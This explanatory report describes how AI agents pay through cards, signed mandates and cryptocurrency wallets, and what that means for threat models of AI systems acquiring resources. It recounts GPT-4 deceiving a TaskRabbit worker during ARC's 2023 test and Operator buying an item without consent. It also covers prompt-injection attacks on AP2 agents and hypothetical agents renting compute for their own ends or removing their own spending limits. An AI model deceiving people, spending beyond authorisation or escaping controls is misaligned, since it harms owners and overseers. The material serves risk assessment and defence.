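# Money, wallets and rented compute as starting resources for AI systems

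## What it means for an AI system to have money

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running code, filling in web pages and calling on other software services. Early agents could not pay for anything. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists products from Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and Coinbase that now let them do so. Some of these products work through bank accounts and card networks. Others use cryptocurrency, which is digital money that a network of computers records in a shared ledger, with no bank in charge.

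Most buyers of these products want agents that shop or pay for data. The products also matter to AI safety because they could extend the reach of an "AI actor", a system that itself pursues a harmful course rather than serving as the tool of a person who does. Its reach would depend partly on what it could buy. The most important purchase would be compute, the processing power on which an AI model runs. Customers can rent whole machines or buy model calls, where a provider runs the model and charges for each request. Unlike a human attacker who runs out of money, an AI actor stops running if its compute bill goes unpaid.

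### Why a threat model states the attacker's means

A threat model is a structured account of how some party could do harm and what stands in the way. Security analysts put the attacker's means first, because a defence that stops a bored student may do nothing against an intelligence service. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project on people who misuse AI models, Zhang (2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The money scale has five steps: under $1,000, up to $50,000, up to $1 million, up to $10 million, and above $10 million. No single attribute determines how dangerous an attacker is. Zhang gives the example of a small cell of extremists, which might have very little money but a good deal of expertise and patience.

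Test results mean little without a record of all this. Suppose two laboratories test whether a model helps attackers, but one assumes a poor amateur and the other a well-funded group. Their results are not comparable, and a reader of the published figures may be unable to tell. Zhang asks only that laboratories state which attacker they assumed, not that they all assume the same one.

That scheme describes people, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, extends the exercise to AI systems that attack the infrastructure hosting them, whether a human or another AI system directs them. According to the agenda, most work of this kind would also be useful if a model began to behave as an attacker with nobody directing it. For an AI actor, the equivalent of the analyst's list is a resource profile: the money, compute, accounts and tools it has at the start, and the people it can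 reach.

A profile of an AI system's starting resources should state both how much money the system has and whether anyone can take it away. Following a model from cybersecurity, Zhang distinguishes equipment that attackers own and control from equipment they use through a third party, who can withdraw access. The same distinction applies to money. Ten thousand dollars on a company card that the company can cancel is a weaker resource than ten thousand dollars that nobody can take away. Access to rented compute can be revoked whatever kind of money paid for it, because someone else owns the machine.

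### Access, capability and propensity

An AI system has money when someone has given it money or left money within its reach. This is a form of access, as distinct from capability, which is what the system can do with that access, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which proposes safeguards against AI systems escaping human control, defines capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions, with good prompting and enough resources, and propensities as the behaviour it tends to show in real use. It divides access into affordances, the resources and opportunities in the system's surroundings, and permissions, the actions the system has authority to take.

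An AI system can have money or accounts, the skill to use them, or a tendency to spend outside its instructions without having the other two. A model may know how to rent a server but be unable to do it because it has no cloud account. If it can create such accounts and manage their credentials, it can allocate resources to itself. A system with a funded wallet still can't make use of the money if it can't find a seller, complete the purchase and get its software running on what it has bought. And a system with both the money and the skill may never spend anything outside its instructions.

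An AI system can be able to spend money without having permission to spend it. A user asked Operator, an agent made by OpenAI, only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, but it bought the item without asking. OpenAI had trained Operator to seek consent before any irreversible step, and that trained habit was the only safeguard against an unauthorized purchase. *The Loss of Control Playbook* classes the incident as a deviation, a minor harm that people can easily contain, and places it far below loss of control. That classification seems right, but the incident is still useful for assessing claims about payment safeguards because it shows the difference between requiring an agent to ask first and making it unable to pay without approval.

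The distinction also affects what a government or company can do. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities and propensities would let a system escape control, or on the levels at which they become dangerous. *The Loss of Control Playbook* therefore recommends acting on affordances and permissions, which people can inspect and restrict today. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that under the European Union's code of practice for AI models, developers must examine propensities and affordances as well as capabilities when they look for sources of risk.

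Experimenters usually isolate one of the three by fixing the others. *PropensityBench* (2025) treats the agent itself as the threat actor and assumes that it is rational and not inherently malicious. It gives the agent simulated tools that stand in for dangerous capabilities, explicitly warns it against using them, puts it under pressure, and measures how likely it is to use them anyway. The result does not depend on whether the agent could have acquired the dangerous ability by itself. The best-known early test of an agent with money instead measured ability and set reluctance aside.

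### Three ways for an agent to pay

Ordinary money generally has to be held at a bank or similar institution. Marino and Juels describe these institutions as a chokepoint, because banks and the governments that oversee them can monitor a transaction, halt it or freeze the account. Identity checks make this possible. Under KYC ("know your customer") rules, a bank must verify its customers' identities, and many cryptocurrency exchanges must do the same. An AI system has no legal identity, so it needs somebody who has one to get access to ordinary money.

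Cryptocurrency replaces the identity check with a private key, a secret number that signs transfers. Whoever can use the key can spend the funds. Many agent payments use stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens, usually issued by a company, that are meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar.

Three arrangements follow from these facts, and they differ in who holds the money and who can interfere.

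| | Human-paid | Delegated payment | Self-held wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the funds | A person or firm, in a bank or card account | The same person or firm, or a company keeping a balance for them | The agent, through a private key that it alone controls |
| Who can refuse a payment | The person, the bank or card company, the seller | The bank, card or wallet company, the seller; the person only through limits set beforehand | The seller; for a stablecoin, also the issuer |
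| Whose identity is on record | The payer's | That of the person or firm who gave permission | Possibly nobody's |
| Who can stop further spending | The person, by not paying | The person, by withdrawing permission; the company, by blocking the account | A stablecoin issuer, by freezing its own token; the owner of the machine, by shutting the agent down |

In the human-paid arrangement, the agent may search, compare and fill the basket, but a person makes or approves every payment. An AI actor in this position has to persuade or deceive somebody each time it wants to buy something. This holds only if the agent cannot use the means of payment itself. If a browser has stored the card details and the agent controls the browser, the agent can pay without the person's approval, as the Operator purchase showed.

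In delegated payment, a person or firm sets spending limits, and the agent can make purchases within them without asking for approval each time. The person or firm can withdraw this permission at any time. Card companies implement this with restricted card numbers and signed records of what the customer authorised. An agent that spends cryptocurrency from a custodial wallet is in much the same position as one that spends from a card, because a company holds the private keys for the customer, and that company or any regulator with power over it can intervene.

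An AI agent with a self-held wallet can hold funds and buy services without going through a sponsor or custodian. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the point where an agent can stop depending on a sponsor. Until then, the sponsor supplies the accounts, compute and means of payment, and can end the agent's operation by revoking credentials. But the paper also identifies what it calls a choke point at this stage. The agent still runs on a particular host or through an account that requires identification, and shutting down that host or account can disable the agent however much money it has.

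The word "alone" in the definition excludes a wallet whose developer kept a copy of the key, because the developer can empty it. In one ownership scheme that Qu and colleagues sketch, a group of agents shares a wallet that the developer funded at the start, and the developer can hinder them all by withdrawing the balance. A report that an agent has its own wallet therefore doesn't show that the agent meets the definition unless it also establishes that no one else can sign transactions.

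*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agent commerce, uses "digital wallet" for blockchain wallets, balances kept by a company, and payment credentials delegated by a person, so the term doesn't show who holds the money. The survey also ranks agents on four levels of autonomy, from only giving advice to managing a portfolio while humans set only general goals. These levels describe how often a person reviews what the agent does, not who holds the money. An agent at the top level could be spending from a card that its owner can cancel in a minute, while a closely supervised agent could hold its own key.

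### The 2023 test of GPT-4

The idea of giving an AI system money to see what it would do is older than the payment products. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC put the model inside a simple program on a cloud computing service that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the program as having "a small amount of money and an account with a language model API". The account let it buy model calls. ARC wanted to know whether such a program could make more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to stop. The system card does not state how much money the program had or explain how it could spend it.

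ARC found that the early versions of OpenAI's model it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves and acquiring resources. It did not have access to the final model and could not fine-tune the versions it had, meaning train them further on a particular kind of task. OpenAI therefore called the findings preliminary and wrote that a reliable judgement of the released model would need more experiments.

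Accounts of the test usually focus on one episode, in which the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the solution. A system that cannot pass a check meant for humans may therefore be able to pay a human to pass it. However, the model was not operating independently. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Beth Barnes explained that her team had no good way to connect the model to the internet, so a person acted as its browser and followed its instructions on where to click. Sometimes a person also chose the best of several outputs or corrected particular mistakes, to estimate what a better-trained model might do.

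Barnes gave "Take this credit card and set up a server running a copy of yourself" as a typical task. This is an example of delegated payment, because the card belongs to someone else, who can cancel it. The team's danger threshold also assumed that no human would resist. Barnes said they did not consider when people might detect a copy and shut it down, or whether it could compete for work with many other AI systems. It was reassuring that the model of the day failed even under these easy conditions, but if it had succeeded, it would still have been unclear whether it could do the same against opposition.

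The team published a fuller study that December, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It defined autonomous replication and adaptation as a cluster of abilities: making money, using it to obtain computing power, installing the system's own software on new machines, and changing strategy when one fails. The team tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on twelve tasks. One task was to set up a Bitcoin wallet ready to send and receive payments. In another, the agent had an Amazon cloud account and had to get an open-source model working on a rented server. For a third, a simulated phishing attack on a student who had consented, the agent had an email account and a debit card. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

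Two details of the method matter when interpreting any later result of this kind. When a model refused a step, the overseers edited its reply into agreement and let it continue, because they were testing ability rather than willingness. In one run of the phishing task this happened ten times, about 6 per cent of the agent's actions. The researchers also supplied account credentials for most tasks, since the agents often failed to open accounts with online services. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent would have obtained access unaided. The scores come from 2023 models and do not show what agents can do in 2026.

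Barnes argued that the damage from most technologies tends to limit itself because a human has to decide when to use them. Systems that act without a person in the loop lack this limit, which Barnes gave as a general reason to worry about them. A person who must approve a payment makes one such decision, and can refuse, ask what the money is for, or leave a name on the record. To find out what direct access to money adds for an AI actor, one has to compare two actors with the same model, tools and skill, only one of which can pay for itself. The other needs a person to pay, but it can still ask people for help, mislead them, or work with whatever its owner has already bought.

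## How agents pay with a person's authority

When an agent pays by card, the money belongs to an identified person or firm, who has to approve the spending at some point. Payment companies differ on when this happens. With human-paid products, the owner must approve each purchase in advance, while with delegated payment, one approval can cover many purchases.

### One purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

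OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet works with "dots", ChatGPT's always-on agents. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026), the rollout began with ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States who are at least 18 and hold an eligible US card.

Suppose one of these subscribers asks her dot to buy a pair of headphones. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* and The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* between them describe the following steps:

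1. She enrols a card once, through a secure form and never by typing the number into the chat. Her bank may ask her to verify the card.
2. The dot finds the headphones and prepares the checkout.
3. Before any money moves, she sees the merchant, the items, the total cost and the selected card. She approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan, and the approval leaves a record of what she allowed.
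4. The card network issues a payment token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The dot pays with the token at the shop's ordinary checkout, and the charge goes to her real card.

Neither the dot nor the shop receives the real card details. In ChatGPT Wallet, the network also issues the token only after the security check, so a dot that did not ask for consent would have nothing to pay with. When OpenAI's Operator agent bought an item without asking, the only safeguard was its trained habit of seeking consent. ChatGPT Wallet's protection does not cover other ways of paying, such as a card stored in a browser that the agent controls.

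Business Today describes the token as single-use, which would prevent a dot from reusing it for a later purchase. It is unclear from the launch reports whether the network would refuse the token at a different shop or for a larger amount. Anyone writing a threat model would need to find this out, because the customer's approval protects her only if the payment has to match the shop and amount she approved.

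Approval does not guarantee a purchase either. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, citing OpenAI's release notes, advises customers to check for the retailer's own confirmation, since some websites may not support purchases by agents. Fraud systems may also reject a legitimate payment. OpenAI recommends that businesses configure their firewalls to recognise signed requests from its agents. These signatures also identify the agents as software, so a shop that does not want to sell to agents can block them.

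At launch, ChatGPT Wallet users approve each purchase themselves. OpenAI intends to add delegated payment, which would let users approve purchases in advance within a set spending limit, category of goods or period of time. Business Today reports that users can already set spending limits and authorise recurring purchases, but Hindustan Times says these controls are not part of the first rollout, and The Paypers describes them as a future step. The latter two reports are more convincing because Business Today's own list of steps has the user approving each purchase.

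### Other card programmes

OpenAI's earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, used the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that OpenAI developed with the payments firm Stripe. At the launch in September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that other AI platforms and payment processors could also use the protocol. According to Stripe, a ChatGPT user asked for product recommendations, chose a product, and paid through a Stripe checkout inside the chat. Stripe then issued a token for the payment. The buyer completed the checkout herself, so this arrangement was also human-paid.

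Instant Checkout worked only with selected merchants. According to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026), OpenAI later shifted towards merchants' own applications and better product discovery. ChatGPT Wallet requires less of merchants because its tokens work in their existing checkouts. The card network issues the token in ChatGPT Wallet, whereas Stripe issued it under the Agentic Commerce Protocol.

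Visa announced a plan with OpenAI in June 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* describes card tokens that are each bound to a specific agent, and user-set spending caps, approval thresholds and merchant restrictions. If Visa enforced that binding, an agent couldn't use a token copied from another agent.

Press accounts differed on how much of this already existed. Fortune (2026) reported that Visa had embedded its network in ChatGPT and enabled the chatbot to complete transactions independently. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) said that agents would "eventually" complete transactions without a manual checkout each time. Visa itself described the infrastructure in the future tense. Five months later, ChatGPT Wallet still required approval for every purchase, which supports the more cautious accounts.

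Visa and OpenAI also intend to explore adding payment tools to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but have announced nothing more definite. Unlike a shopping agent, which buys things like headphones and groceries, a coding agent would most obviously buy cloud machines and model calls, the purchases that matter most to an AI actor.

Banks worry that customers will overspend, that agents will buy the wrong item, or that customers will deny having authorised a transaction, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT*. The report also describes Mastercard's AI shopping features as smaller in scale than Visa's.

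Mastercard also has a system called Verifiable Intent, which produces a proof of what the customer authorised. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) points out that this proof helps to settle a dispute afterwards but does not prevent the payment. In a pilot of another Mastercard programme, Agent Pay for Machines, software made nine payments to two suppliers within an approved budget. This is delegated payment, though closer to business purchasing than to shopping. Nine payments can show that the parts work together, but not how often the system would fail in ordinary use or how well the budget would hold against an agent trying to exceed it.

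| Programme or feature | Who approves a payment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet, single purchases | The user, each time | Live since 13 November 2026 for a limited group in the United States |
| ChatGPT Wallet, purchases within preset limits | The user, once in advance | Announced |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol, through Instant Checkout | The user, each time | Launched in September 2025; OpenAI later changed its shopping strategy |
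| Visa's agent tokens and user-set limits in OpenAI products | The user, each time or through limits | Announced in June 2026; Visa tokens now work in ChatGPT Wallet, but user-set limits do not |
| Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines | Whoever approves the budget | Pilot |

### Signed mandates in Google's AP2

ChatGPT Wallet keeps a record of each approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, standardises such records so that the merchant and the payment companies can check them independently. Google released the first version in 2025, mainly for purchases that the user approves on the spot, and version 0.2 in April 2026 added support for purchases made while the user is away (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, *Beyond the Mandate*, 2026). Standards work now continues within the FIDO Alliance, an industry body.

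AP2 adds signed permissions to whatever shopping system the parties use. It does not provide a shop or move money. Payment can be by card or another method, and one published sample uses x402, an open protocol that lets software pay as part of a web request.

A mandate in AP2 is a digitally signed record of what a person has authorised an agent to buy. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two types. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods, and the agent shows it to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the money, and the agent shows it to the credential provider, which is the wallet or other service that supplies the user's card. The card network and the merchant's payment processor may also check the Payment Mandate. Either type can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose, while a closed mandate authorises one particular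 basket and payment.

If the user is present, the agent assembles a basket and the merchant signs it. The agent then drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than a language model. After the user reads the terms there and consents, the trusted surface signs the mandates. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token, which the agent takes to the merchant along with the Checkout Mandate.

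If the user will be away, she first approves open mandates on the same kind of screen. These name her agent's cryptographic key. When the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs the closed mandates with that key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase falls within her limits.

| Mandate | Who signs | What it shows in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
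| Open Checkout Mandate | The user, or the agent's provider after the user consents | Which merchants and goods the user allowed |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | As above if the user is present; the agent if she is away | Which exact basket the signer approved |
| Open Payment Mandate | The user, or the agent's provider after the user consents | Which payees, amounts, cards and dates the user allowed |
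| Closed Payment Mandate | As above if the user is present; the agent if she is away | How much the signer agreed to pay, to whom, and with which card |

How well a mandate proves the user's consent depends on who signs it. In one model, the user signs with a digital credential from an issuer that the merchant or payment company trusts. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows her the terms and signs with its own key, so the mandate is good evidence only to someone who trusts that company. The specification therefore requires the company to keep its signing key out of the agent's reach.

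A hash, a short code calculated from a document, links the records. Any change to the document changes the code. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the basket that the merchant signed, so if someone attaches a payment permission to a different basket, the hashes won't match. The merchant and the payment processor also return signed receipts that refer to the mandates they accepted or rejected.

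Suppose a customer says she never agreed to a $250 charge for headphones. An investigator would recalculate the hashes, verify the signatures and match the receipts to the mandates. If the customer had been present, the closed mandates would show whether she approved the basket and the amount. If she had been away, they would show that her agent chose the basket, and the open mandates would show whether $250 was within her limits. The records establish what each party saw and signed, but they don't determine who bears the loss, because the specification leaves others to handle disputes.

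### A monthly cap, two shops and an expiry date

To see what AP2's limits can enforce, suppose an office manager wants an agent to buy supplies from two shops, Arden Paper and Bell Office, for no more than $200 a month.

AP2 has no simple setting for a monthly budget. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines a budget as a running total, with no monthly reset. If the budget were $200 for the year, the agent could spend it all in December and have nothing left for later months. If it were $2,400, the agent could spend it all in the first week. The documentation also has a recurrence rule that can be set to "monthly", but this restricts how often the agent may pay, so it would allow only one purchase a month.

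The manager can get the intended result by signing a new pair of open mandates each month. The December pair names the two shops, sets a budget of $200, lets the agent buy on demand and expires at the end of 31 December. AP2 can also restrict the goods, but it checks one list of goods against one complete basket and doesn't support splitting the list across several orders. The manager therefore leaves out that restriction, so the agent may buy anything the two shops sell.

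| Date | Shop | Price | Approved so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December | Arden Paper | $80 | $0 | Passes |
| 9 December | Corner Supplies | $20 | $80 | Fails, because the shop is not on the list |
| 15 December | Bell Office | $130 | $80 | Fails, because the total would reach $210 |
| 20 December | Bell Office | $120 | $80 | Passes, because the total is exactly $200 |
| 28 December | Arden Paper | $5 | $200 | Fails, because the budget is used up |
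| 4 January | Arden Paper | $40 | $200 | Fails, because the mandate has expired |

Only approved payments count towards the budget, so the refusal on 15 December leaves $120 for a later purchase. AP2 requires ordinary code to carry out these checks, even where a language model handles the rest of a merchant's or payment company's communication. An agent therefore can't get an exception by arguing for one. If a merchant can't tell whether a purchase meets the terms, it can return an error that sends the decision back to the user.

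The limits are less secure in other respects. Somebody has to keep a running total of spending against the budget. An agent might also sign two purchases at nearly the same time under a permission meant for one. The specification forbids this, but makes the non-AI part of the shopping agent's own software mainly responsible for preventing it. Payment companies "may" reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. A developer who let the language model use the signing key freely would therefore remove a safeguard that the rest of the system relies on.

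Withdrawing permission also depends largely on the agent's software. The AP2 specification recommends that a shopping agent give users a way to manage active mandates, and that each mandate have the shortest expiry that leaves time to finish the task. A sample mandate for a pair of shoes lasts one hour. The specification does not cover managing mandates through a separate wallet or bank application. A user who suspects her own agent would therefore be safer blocking the card or waiting for a short mandate to expire than using a cancel button in the agent's application.

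### What a valid signature leaves unproved

These checks compare a purchase with its written terms, but none tests whether the agent understood the request. An agent may misread what the user wanted and draft a mandate that the user approves too quickly. It may also make a poor choice within clear limits. Dishonest sellers can cause such choices through prompt injection, in which outside text, such as a product description, changes what a language model does.

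AP2's documentation calls the prevention of prompt injection "infeasible" and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on mandates to contain the damage, which works only if someone has set limits in them. In the December example, a deceived agent could waste at most $200, and only at two named shops.

Debi and colleagues, in *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), published the first attacks of this kind on AP2. They built a shopping system that followed AP2's procedure for a user who is present, then used manipulated content to change product rankings and extract another user's data. Louck and colleagues, who later extended this work, report that it used only ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes, with one Google model. The study had no comparison runs with harmless content and did not test a defence. It showed that the attacks were possible but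 could not reliably estimate how often they would succeed.

Louck and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests in September 2026. They assumed that the user, the agent and the wallet were all honest and that a malicious merchant controlled only the free text of its listings. Their main tests used the small Google models that AP2's sample agents specify by default, or the build due to replace them. The merchant's text had one of three aims:

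- To make the agent look up another customer's payment methods. This succeeded in 90% of tests. The lookup returns labels, such as a card brand and its last four digits, rather than full card numbers.
- To make the agent assemble a basket that differed from what the user had seen. This succeeded in 56% of tests, and the resulting basket still had valid signatures.
- To make the agent choose a more expensive product by means of one factual claim. This succeeded in 73.3% of tests.

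The factual claim is the hardest of the three to defend against, because it contains no command. Developers can train a model to ignore orders in a product listing, but not to ignore facts about the product, which a shopping agent needs to compare goods. Louck and colleagues found that this attack worked on all seventeen Google models they tested. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of the two models from other companies, so training may be able to solve much of the problem. But a buyer has no easy way to pick out a resistant model, because neither vendor, price nor general capability predicted resistance in their tests.

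The success rates measure the agents' behavior, not fraud among real customers. The team tested the sample agent for purchases with the user present, where a person would still confirm the basket and might notice a higher price. The sample also leaves AP2's list of constraints empty, so no purchase can violate them. A developer who copied it would get valid signatures without the limits meant to contain a deceived agent.

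Setting the limits would stop some of these attacks but not all. A price ceiling blocks an expensive substitute only if the substitute costs more than the ceiling. The lookup of another customer's cards happens before there is a basket, so there is no mandate yet to restrict it. Louck and colleagues built a defence that removes the customer's identifier from the agent's control and compares every line of the basket with the listing the user saw. In their tests, it blocked the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchase. The attack that uses a factual claim leaves no mismatch to detect, so the defence asks the user to confirm any spending she did not authorise. She can avoid these interruptions by stating a budget at the start.

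Aviv and colleagues examined the whole AP2 protocol rather than one type of attack. They catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one configuration. They had no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. Their results therefore apply to the design and a laboratory version of it. A bank or large merchant might add fraud checks that the laboratory version lacked, or introduce mistakes of its own.

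In all of these studies, the agent is deceived. An agent acting for its own purposes could exploit the same gap without a merchant's help. Suppose its owner had signed a mandate allowing $200 of spending at a cloud provider for a software project. The agent could rent a server for a purpose of its own, and the seller, amount and date would all satisfy the mandate. The signatures would prove that the owner had permitted that kind of spending, and investigators could use the records to identify the owner and the provider, but not to learn what the server was for.

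## How agents hold and spend cryptocurrency

A cryptocurrency network accepts any payment with a valid signature. Unlike a bank handling a card payment, it keeps no record of whose account the money comes from, so control over an agent's money depends on who can use the signing key.

### How a signature moves money

A cryptocurrency wallet stores keys, while the money itself is a balance listed under an address in a shared ledger. To create an address, wallet software picks a very large random number, the private key, and calculates the address from it. Nobody can feasibly run the calculation backwards, so the owner can give the address to strangers without revealing the key.

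Suppose an agent wants to send $10 to a seller. Its wallet software writes a short message containing the amount and the seller's address, then signs it with the private key. The computers that maintain the ledger can check the signature without seeing the key, and changing the amount or address after signing would make the signature invalid. They also check that the agent's address has enough money and that the message isn't a copy of an earlier one. If these checks pass, they move $10 from the agent's balance to the seller's.

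The network doesn't check the identity of whoever signs a transaction. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) therefore describes the power to sign as a bearer asset, like a banknote. A company that issues a login can limit what it allows or cancel it later, but nobody can cancel a private key. If a thief copies a key, the owner has to move the money to a new address before the thief takes it, because the network can't reverse a completed transfer.

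*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can also open an account and move funds without registration or identification. An agent that can run code can therefore create an address without help, but the address will be empty until somebody sends money to it.

### Four wallet designs

A language model uses other software to calculate signatures, and somebody else may control that software. People use the term "agent wallet" for at least four designs.

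In a company-run wallet, the company keeps the private key and the agent sends it instructions through a software interface. The company's servers check each instruction against the customer's limits before signing. The company can refuse any payment, and the customer can stop all payments by cancelling the agent's login. AgentCore Payments, which Amazon's cloud business has released in preview, gives a similar degree of control. Amazon built it with Coinbase and Stripe, according to Coin Insider. BlockEden.xyz, a blockchain company's blog, describes a managed wallet that belongs to a specific human and has a spending limit for each session. Such a wallet is a form of delegated payment.

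A programmable account puts the spending limits on the blockchain. It is a small program, or smart contract, that holds the funds and releases them only when a payment meets its rules. Algithami explains that standards such as ERC-4337 separate the authority to make a payment from ownership of the key, so an owner can give an agent a key that works only within limits. The office manager who wanted to spend at most $200 a month at two shops could write that rule directly, including the monthly reset that Google's AP2 protocol lacks. The network would then enforce it even if the agent's software failed. But the program can check only what is on the ledger, such as addresses and amounts, so it can't tell whether the agent bought printer paper or a gift card. Whoever can change the rules can also block payments or lift the limits, so an agent that got the administrator's key could remove its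 own limits.

The third design protects the key by splitting it or sealing it away. When several parties each hold a share of a key, a minimum number of them must cooperate to produce a signature. This defends against theft, since a thief with one share can't sign, but it also determines who can block a payment. If the agent and its owner hold the only two shares and signing takes both, either can block a payment. If a wallet company holds a third share and any two are enough, the owner can't stop a payment that the agent and the company both sign.

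Developers can instead seal the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter, barring flaws. The software inside signs only under the conditions its author wrote, so whoever can update that software ultimately decides what gets signed. Allen and colleagues distinguish confidentiality and integrity from availability, and a TEE provides only the first two, because the operator can still switch the machine off. If the only copy of a key is in a TEE that is offline, neither thieves nor the owner can reach the money. Developers can also put the whole agent in a TEE, along with its key.

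In a self-held wallet, only the agent holds the key, so nobody can use the wallet itself to block a payment. Keeping sole control of the key is difficult. In the simplest version, the key is a file on a rented server, and the server's owner could copy it. An intruder could also copy it, or use prompt injection to make the agent reveal it. If the agent loses the file, it also loses the money, because no company can restore access.

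| Design | Who signs | Who can block a payment through the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Company-run wallet | The company, on the agent's instruction | The company; the customer, by cancelling the agent's access |
| Programmable account | The agent, within the account's rules | Whoever sets or can change the rules |
| Split key | Enough of the shareholders together | Any holders whose refusal leaves too few shares |
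| Key sealed in a TEE | The software inside the TEE | Whoever controls that software; the machine's operator, by switching it off |
| Key held by the agent alone | The agent | Nobody |

Coinbase, which runs a cryptocurrency exchange, and Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, both offer wallets for agents. To place a wallet in the table, an analyst would need to know whether the company takes part in every signature, who can change the spending limits, and whether a customer can export the key. A company that must help to sign can refuse a payment, but it loses that power if the agent exports the key and has the only copy.

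Circle and Coinbase can also intervene outside the wallet. Circle can freeze USDC in any wallet, and Coinbase controls Base, the blockchain that carries much of this traffic. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026), from an outlet that favours Bitcoin, objects that these payments are "permissionless" in name only, since each one depends on two trusted companies. The objection is sound for USDC on Base. If an agent holds its own key, the wallet company can't stop it, but Circle and Coinbase still can through their control of USDC and Base.

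### A payment through x402

The web has had a code for "Payment Required", number 402, since the 1990s, but almost nobody used it. In May 2025, Coinbase launched x402, the protocol for payments within a web request, which uses this code. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* credits Coinbase and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, with incubating the protocol. The x402 Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, took over the protocol in April 2026. Webeconomia's *Pagamenti agentici* (2026) lists Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare, Circle and the AI developer Anthropic among the foundation's more than twenty members.

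To use a paid data service in the ordinary way, a customer opens an account, passes an identity check, buys credit and looks after an access key. A buyer using x402 needs only a wallet, as Cloudflare explains in its developer documentation. Suppose an agent wants a weather report that costs one cent:

1. **Request.** The agent asks the seller's server for the report.
2. **Price.** The server replies with code 402 and the terms, which include the amount, the currency, the blockchain and the seller's address.
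3. **Signature.** The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for one cent. No money has moved yet.
4. **Repeated request.** The agent asks for the report again and attaches the signed authorisation.
5. **Verification.** The server checks that the signature is valid, the terms match and the agent has enough money. It usually delegates this check to a facilitator, a company that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf.
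6. **Settlement.** The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network's fee, known as gas. One cent moves from the agent's address to the seller's.
7. **Delivery.** The server sends the report with a receipt.

The authorisation specifies the payee, the amount, a validity period and a one-time number that prevents reuse. The facilitator therefore can't redirect the money or take more, and it never holds the funds. The validity period protects the payer only if the expiry date is sensible. A sample payment in the developer documentation *x402 Facilitator API* sets that date to the largest number the field can hold, so the authorisation would in practice never expire.

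Some sellers do the work before settling the payment. One implementation, described on Hex, a library of software packages, verifies the payment, does the work, and settles only if the work succeeds. The buyer still has to trust the seller to follow this order. *A402* (2026), which proposes a replacement for x402, objects that facilitators broadcast payments without checking that the seller has delivered anything. A cardholder who received nothing could dispute the charge, while an x402 buyer would have to ask the seller for a refund.

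The seller chooses the facilitator, so an agent that a facilitator rejects can't switch to another on its own. It would need to find another seller, possibly one that runs its own facilitator, which the software on Hex also allows. No person reviews a payment after the agent signs it and before the facilitator broadcasts it. Any human approval or spending limit has to be applied earlier, in the wallet, so the four designs matter even when every agent uses the same protocol.

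### The cost of 1,000 calls at one cent each

If the agent needs 1,000 weather reports, it will spend $10. Paying for each report separately by card, with a fixed fee of 30 cents per payment, would add $300 in fees. The usual solution is to buy $10 of credit in a single card payment, but somebody then has to open an account with the seller and pay before knowing how many reports the agent will need. According to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*, Circle expects cards to be used for purchases that consumers initiate and stablecoins for payments between machines.

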